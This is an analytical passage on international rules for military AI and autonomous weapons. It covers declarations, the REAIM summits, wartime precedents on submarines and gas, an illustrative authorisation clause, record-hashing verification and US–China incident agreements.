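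Outside the CCW, governments have made political commitments about military AI in general. The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it. Under the declaration, military use of AI has to be accountable and within a responsible human chain of command and control. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, and personnel should use appropriate care and have enough training to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. The November revision dropped a clause on human control over nuclear decisions.

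The declaration closely resembles Directive 3000.09 and has the same weakness, because it spreads duties over many people without identifying who is accountable for an attack. However, it covers decision-support software, which the Geneva elements mostly leave out. This category includes the targeting tools used in Gaza and Iran.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM.

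| Summit | On responsibility | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Human oversight, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacity | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited; Israel |
| Seoul, September 2024 | People remain responsible, and responsibility can never pass to machines | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
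| A Coruña, February 2026 | People are responsible for AI-powered weapons, under clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states present, including Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |

The wording on responsibility became firmer while the most important signatories left, but one trend did not necessarily cause the other. The American government changed in January 2025 and became more hostile to international rules on AI generally, and the Pentagon itself professes the principle that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons. But the summits had no way to keep a government that lost interest. The United States left by not signing the next document, and did not have to withdraw from anything or give notice.

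### A treaty or a declaration

The best argument for a treaty is that it binds a state until the state publicly withdraws, whereas a political commitment lasts only as long as the government's interest in it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced in 2025 that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. But they had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons, and their parliaments debated the decision. A treaty also usually requires its members to change their national law, which gives an officer who refuses an unlawful order a stronger authority to cite than a summit communiqué.

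A small group of opponents can block a CCW protocol because the talks in Geneva require consensus, but the other governments can still agree on a treaty elsewhere. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the General Assembly adopted it by a vote. Like-minded governments negotiated the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN's disarmament bodies.

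Such a treaty would probably lack the states that matter most. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine convention, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. If the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out, the treaty would bind mainly armies that have few of them, and members facing a rival outside it would be tempted to leave, as Russia's neighbours left the landmine convention. The treaty could still influence states outside it through reputation and trade, as the landmine ban did, and through allies who refuse to take part in certain operations. But landmines had few military defenders by the 1990s, and armies value autonomous drones far more.

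The case for a declaration starts with this difficulty. Governments that would never accept a court's judgement on their targeting may accept a shared list of good practices, which they can revise as quickly as the software changes. A declaration can also be broader than a treaty because its signatories risk less. The American declaration covers all military AI, and most American allies supported it at its height. Practices that major armies follow could protect more civilians than a ban they reject, if the real dangers are poor training, hurried approvals and badly tested software.

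This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The main advantage of the declarations was that they could include the United States, but in A Coruña they no longer did. Neither the declarations nor the Geneva talks have bound Russia, and under either approach outsiders cannot easily check whether an armed force complies. The declarations also avoid the questions that divided states in Geneva, so it is unclear how much states agreed on when they signed the same sentence about human responsibility.

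Treaties and declarations suit different rules. A prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people suits a treaty because it is short, unlikely to need frequent revision, and most valuable if a government cannot drop it in a crisis. Standards for testing, interfaces and officer training fit a declaration better because they change with the technology. Limits on area, duration and the number of attacks are the hardest to assign to either form, because they change from mission to mission but also determine whether a commander understood what he or she released. In September, the states that wanted a limit on the number of attacks could not keep it even in a non-binding text.

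## Writing a norm that holds in a crisis

Some sceptics object to any wording. They argue that governments obey rules of restraint when obeying is easy and abandon them once survival is at stake, so the limit on attacks that states dropped in Geneva would not have held in a war. The Second World War is a fair test of this argument. Britain and Germany had agreed before the war to restrict both submarines and poison gas, and they kept the agreement on gas but not the one on submarines.

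### Submarines and gas in the Second World War

Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the people on board in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Hitler still hoped to avoid a full war with Britain and had ordered his captains to obey the protocol. But Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures that stretched the rules, and German submariners cited those measures when they asked for the restrictions to be lifted. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

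The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, though many parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Britain and Germany both expected gas attacks and prepared for them, yet neither used gas against the other on the battlefield, even as the German state collapsed in 1945. But Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its death camps, and Japan used gas against Chinese troops.

The American political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributed the difference to military culture, an armed force's beliefs about the right way to fight. His 1995 book *Cooperation under Fire* compares submarine warfare, the bombing of civilians and gas. Germany's submarine service prized aggression and saw merchant ships as its natural targets. Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) reports that its crews had so little training in the protocol that they needed written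 instructions on the eve of war. German generals, by contrast, wanted fast advances, which gas would have slowed. Britain's air force did not want to give up explosive bombs to make room for gas.

The best evidence for this view is how governments reacted to accidents. In 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it and kept the incident out of its propaganda. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and he was believed. But the Royal Air Force had prepared to bomb cities, and when twelve German bombers strayed over London in August 1940 and killed four people, Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day.

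Legro tested four theories on seven cases. The theory based on culture correctly predicted all seven, compared with three for the theory that armed forces tend to use whatever they have routines for. But all seven cases come from two countries in one war, and Legro himself judged what each theory predicted.

Other explanations also fit much of the record. Fear of retaliation would explain why Japan used gas in China, which could not reply in kind, though it does not explain why bombing escalated when both sides could retaliate. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), argue that limits last when states find them desirable and can feasibly comply and check on each other. The submarine rules were hard to comply with, because a submarine that surfaced to warn a ship exposed itself to attack, and it had no room for survivors. Schelling stressed simplicity, since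 both sides can recognise a rule of "no gas" but would argue about how much and where if some gas were allowed.

Some rules hold in war, despite what the sceptics claim, but autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than gas because armies want them and most proposed rules restrict their use without banning them. A rule for them is more likely to hold if forces can obey it without losing the fight, outsiders can recognise a breach, and officers have practised following it before the war.

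### The parts of a workable rule

A rule needs a named authoriser, or everyone involved can blame someone else. It should also state the authoriser's rank, because a minister is too far away to know the area and a lieutenant may be too junior to refuse. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, ask that every attack have an accountable commander and an accountable operator. Each would hold a physical key containing a personal code, and the weapon would not work without both keys.

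Limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks stop an officer from authorising things that he or she cannot foresee. The limits have to work together because, for example, the area a weapon can reach depends on how long it flies. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can reach about 870 square kilometres around its launch point in ten minutes, and 36 times as much in an hour. The number of attacks matters even when the weapon is accurate. If each attack has an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong thing, the chance of at least one such mistake is 18 per cent over ten attacks and 64 per cent over fifty.

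A duty to stop or seek new authority when the facts change keeps forces from acting on an outdated order. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire if they lack the information to judge an attack, and operators to refuse to use a weapon they do not firmly control. Neither commanders nor operators could blame the technology afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann would also forbid commanders to rely on a machine's processing of raw data. This goes too far, because no officer can read an unprocessed radar signal.

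Records prevent people from changing their account of what they knew to suit the outcome. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, investigators could compare what the ship's system had shown with what sailors had reported. Records for an autonomous weapon should also include the test results and warnings seen by the person who authorised its use. They would also protect junior officers by showing who set the pace and who ignored a warning.

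Without an investigation and a remedy, breaking the other parts of the norm has no consequences. The captain of U-30 received only a minimal rebuke, according to Legro, while the crews who had bombed London by mistake were transferred to the infantry. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not count this in his sentence, partly because Britain and the United States had fought the same way. The investigators should therefore come from outside the chain of command and have a deadline for publishing their findings. Victims should receive compensation even if nobody was at fault, as in Crootof's proposal for war torts.

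### The emergency exception

A rule that requires a person to approve each attack, with no exceptions, would have the same weakness as the submarine protocol. The captain of the frigate in case A would have to break the rule or risk losing the ship. Most captains would break it, their superiors would forgive them, and other officers would conclude that the rule was for peacetime.

An exception that is too loose does just as much harm. If officers may depart from the rule whenever "security requires", every war qualifies, and the people who decide are the ones who want to use the weapon. The American waiver for "urgent military need" leaves that phrase undefined and has no expiry date. Deadlines alone do not solve the problem. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must end the use of forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration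 kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the campaign was not "hostilities".

The trigger should therefore be something that others can observe. Gubrud and Altmann, who want a ban on autonomous weapons, would exempt systems that intercept missiles and shells aimed at vehicles or places with people in them, if human reactions are too slow. A person would have to supervise the system, which would be barred from attacking people and would have to wait for a human decision as long as safety allowed. The last condition is hard to meet, because a ship that waits for an officer's decision may lose its chance of a second shot at each missile.

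The officer responsible for the people in danger has to be able to invoke the exception, since nobody else can act in 83 seconds. But someone else should decide whether to extend it, because an officer who has just survived an attack has a strong reason to leave the automatic mode on. The exception should last hours, with a cap on extensions, because a crisis can last for months.

A report should follow within a day, stating what the threat was, why nobody could approve each shot, and what the weapon hit. Reports also reveal patterns. If a ship's captain invokes the exception forty times in a month, either the ship's ordinary limits are too tight or the captain is abusing the exception.

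### An illustrative clause

No treaty or national law contains the following clause. It is an illustration, and negotiators could change its numbers.

1. Only a named officer who commands a ship, a battalion or a larger force may authorise a weapon to select and attack targets by itself. The officer must know how the weapon performed in tests under similar conditions.
2. The order must set limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
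3. The weapon must stop attacking when it reaches a limit or loses contact with its operators. The operators must stop it when new facts make an unlawful attack likely. Only a new order may restart it. An order may let a weapon continue without contact only against objects that are military by nature, where the officer has good reason to expect no civilians.
4. In an emergency, the commander of a ship or a defended place may exceed the limits on duration and number, or act before setting them, for up to 12 hours. This applies only to intercepting missiles, shells or uncrewed aircraft that are about to hit people in that ship or place. A superior may extend the period once, by 12 hours.
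5. The commander must report each emergency use within 24 hours to a superior and to an inspector outside the chain of command. Armed forces must keep sealed records of every order and attack. If civilians die, the inspector must publish findings within six months, and the state must compensate the victims whether or not anyone was at fault.

Suppose that in case A the captain, on entering the strait, authorised automatic fire for six hours against low, fast objects on a collision course, with a maximum of ten engagements. The height limit excludes airliners. If the defence needs twelve engagements, the captain can invoke paragraph 4 in one sentence to exceed the maximum, and report it the next day. Paragraph 4 covers interceptions, not a strike on the launch site on the coast. That strike needs a separate order, which the rules of engagement may reserve for an admiral.

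In case B, the drone must turn back. It lost contact before anyone chose a truck, trucks are not military by nature, and families are using the road. The emergency exception does not apply even if the artillery is shelling friendly troops, because the drone would be searching for guns, not stopping a shell in flight. Turning back may leave those troops under fire, and a commander whose soldiers are dying may be tempted to ignore the clause. But the commander knows the rule before launch and can prepare for jamming, for instance by using a drone controlled through an optical fibre.

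If the commander sets the drone to continue anyway and it hits an ambulance, the order proves the breach. Investigators would not need to show that the commander intended or foresaw harm to civilians, the point on which war crimes charges tend to fail. States would still have to decide on a penalty, and dismissal from command is more realistic than prison.

The term "defended place" is the weakest part of the clause. A general could call a whole front a defended place and keep automatic fire running along it, so an actual text would need to set a maximum size for such a place.

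### Checking compliance

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. Nobody can count autonomous weapons that way, because an autonomous drone differs from other drones only in its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, doubts that armed forces would let foreign inspectors read their code. Even if they did, a technician could load a different version after the inspectors left.

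Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists, therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and nobody can work back from it to the contents. The box stores the hash with the time.
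3. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes regularly.
5. Months later, when the information has lost its military value, the inspectors ask for the records of certain attacks and compute the hashes again. If they match, nobody has changed the records.

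Inspectors could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could control. If 2 per cent of an army's attacks broke the rule and the records showed each breach, checking 100 attacks at random would find at least one breach about 87 per cent of the time.

The scheme tests whether a person commanded each attack, but it could also support a looser rule that requires only prior authorisation. If a commander's order and its limits were sealed before launch, the commander could not widen those limits after a mistake.

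Critics doubt that any such scheme would work. Altmann quotes an American government commission on AI that called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although the commission also recommended looking for technical solutions. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's more general point that information proving compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Hashes reduce this problem by delaying disclosure, but the state must eventually hand over some records.

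A state could also keep a second fleet without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, reply that inspections and national intelligence would expose any violation large enough to matter strategically. This argument is more convincing for large programmes than for a few hundred cheap drones. Altmann concedes that nobody has studied cheating systematically and that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack need a different procedure. He suggests that they send their data to the control station beforehand, but a drone cannot do this if its communications are jammed.

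Even a genuine record shows only that a person gave the command. It does not show whether they checked the target, although the video would show how little time each approval took.

### Agreements on incidents between rivals

The American and Soviet navies found a more modest way to calm a crisis while it is happening, which records that inspectors read months later cannot do. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at sea, sometimes colliding. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated an agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. The two governments signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* records that it took effect the same day.

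The Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres, forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side, and set up regular consultations. It did not limit the number or type of ships, and it needed no inspectors because each navy could see how the other behaved.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a counterpart for autonomous systems in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security. Their proposal would regulate a drone's visible behaviour, since outsiders cannot see its code. Governments could agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should act near each other, notify each other of deployments in disputed areas, and keep a hotline for incidents. They could also mark autonomous craft or keep them out of certain areas.

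Ideally, breaking such rules would be against a state's own interest. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous systems might fire only if fired upon, a rule that would be stable if every country followed it. But this works only if the systems recognise an attack correctly. A misidentified drone could start a clash in the strait without either side breaking the rule. A hotline would help only if the systems paused long enough for someone to use it.

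Horowitz returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where he expects an agreement to work best in peacetime and notes that it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident. The German officer at Anzio accepted such an explanation without proof, but a government that has just lost a ship may not. Sealed records could help. Altmann suggests that even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is authentic.

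China and the United States already have agreements of this kind, from 1998 and 2014, though dangerous encounters continued after both. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed the 2014 rules on air and sea encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Neither agreement specifically covers autonomous systems.

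Newer talks do cover AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the AI arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Negotiators were still working on the military memorandum in mid-November, according to Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, which cites the *South China Morning Post* and attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration.

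Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). If "involved" includes a captain who switched on the automatic mode hours earlier, neither navy would have to change anything.
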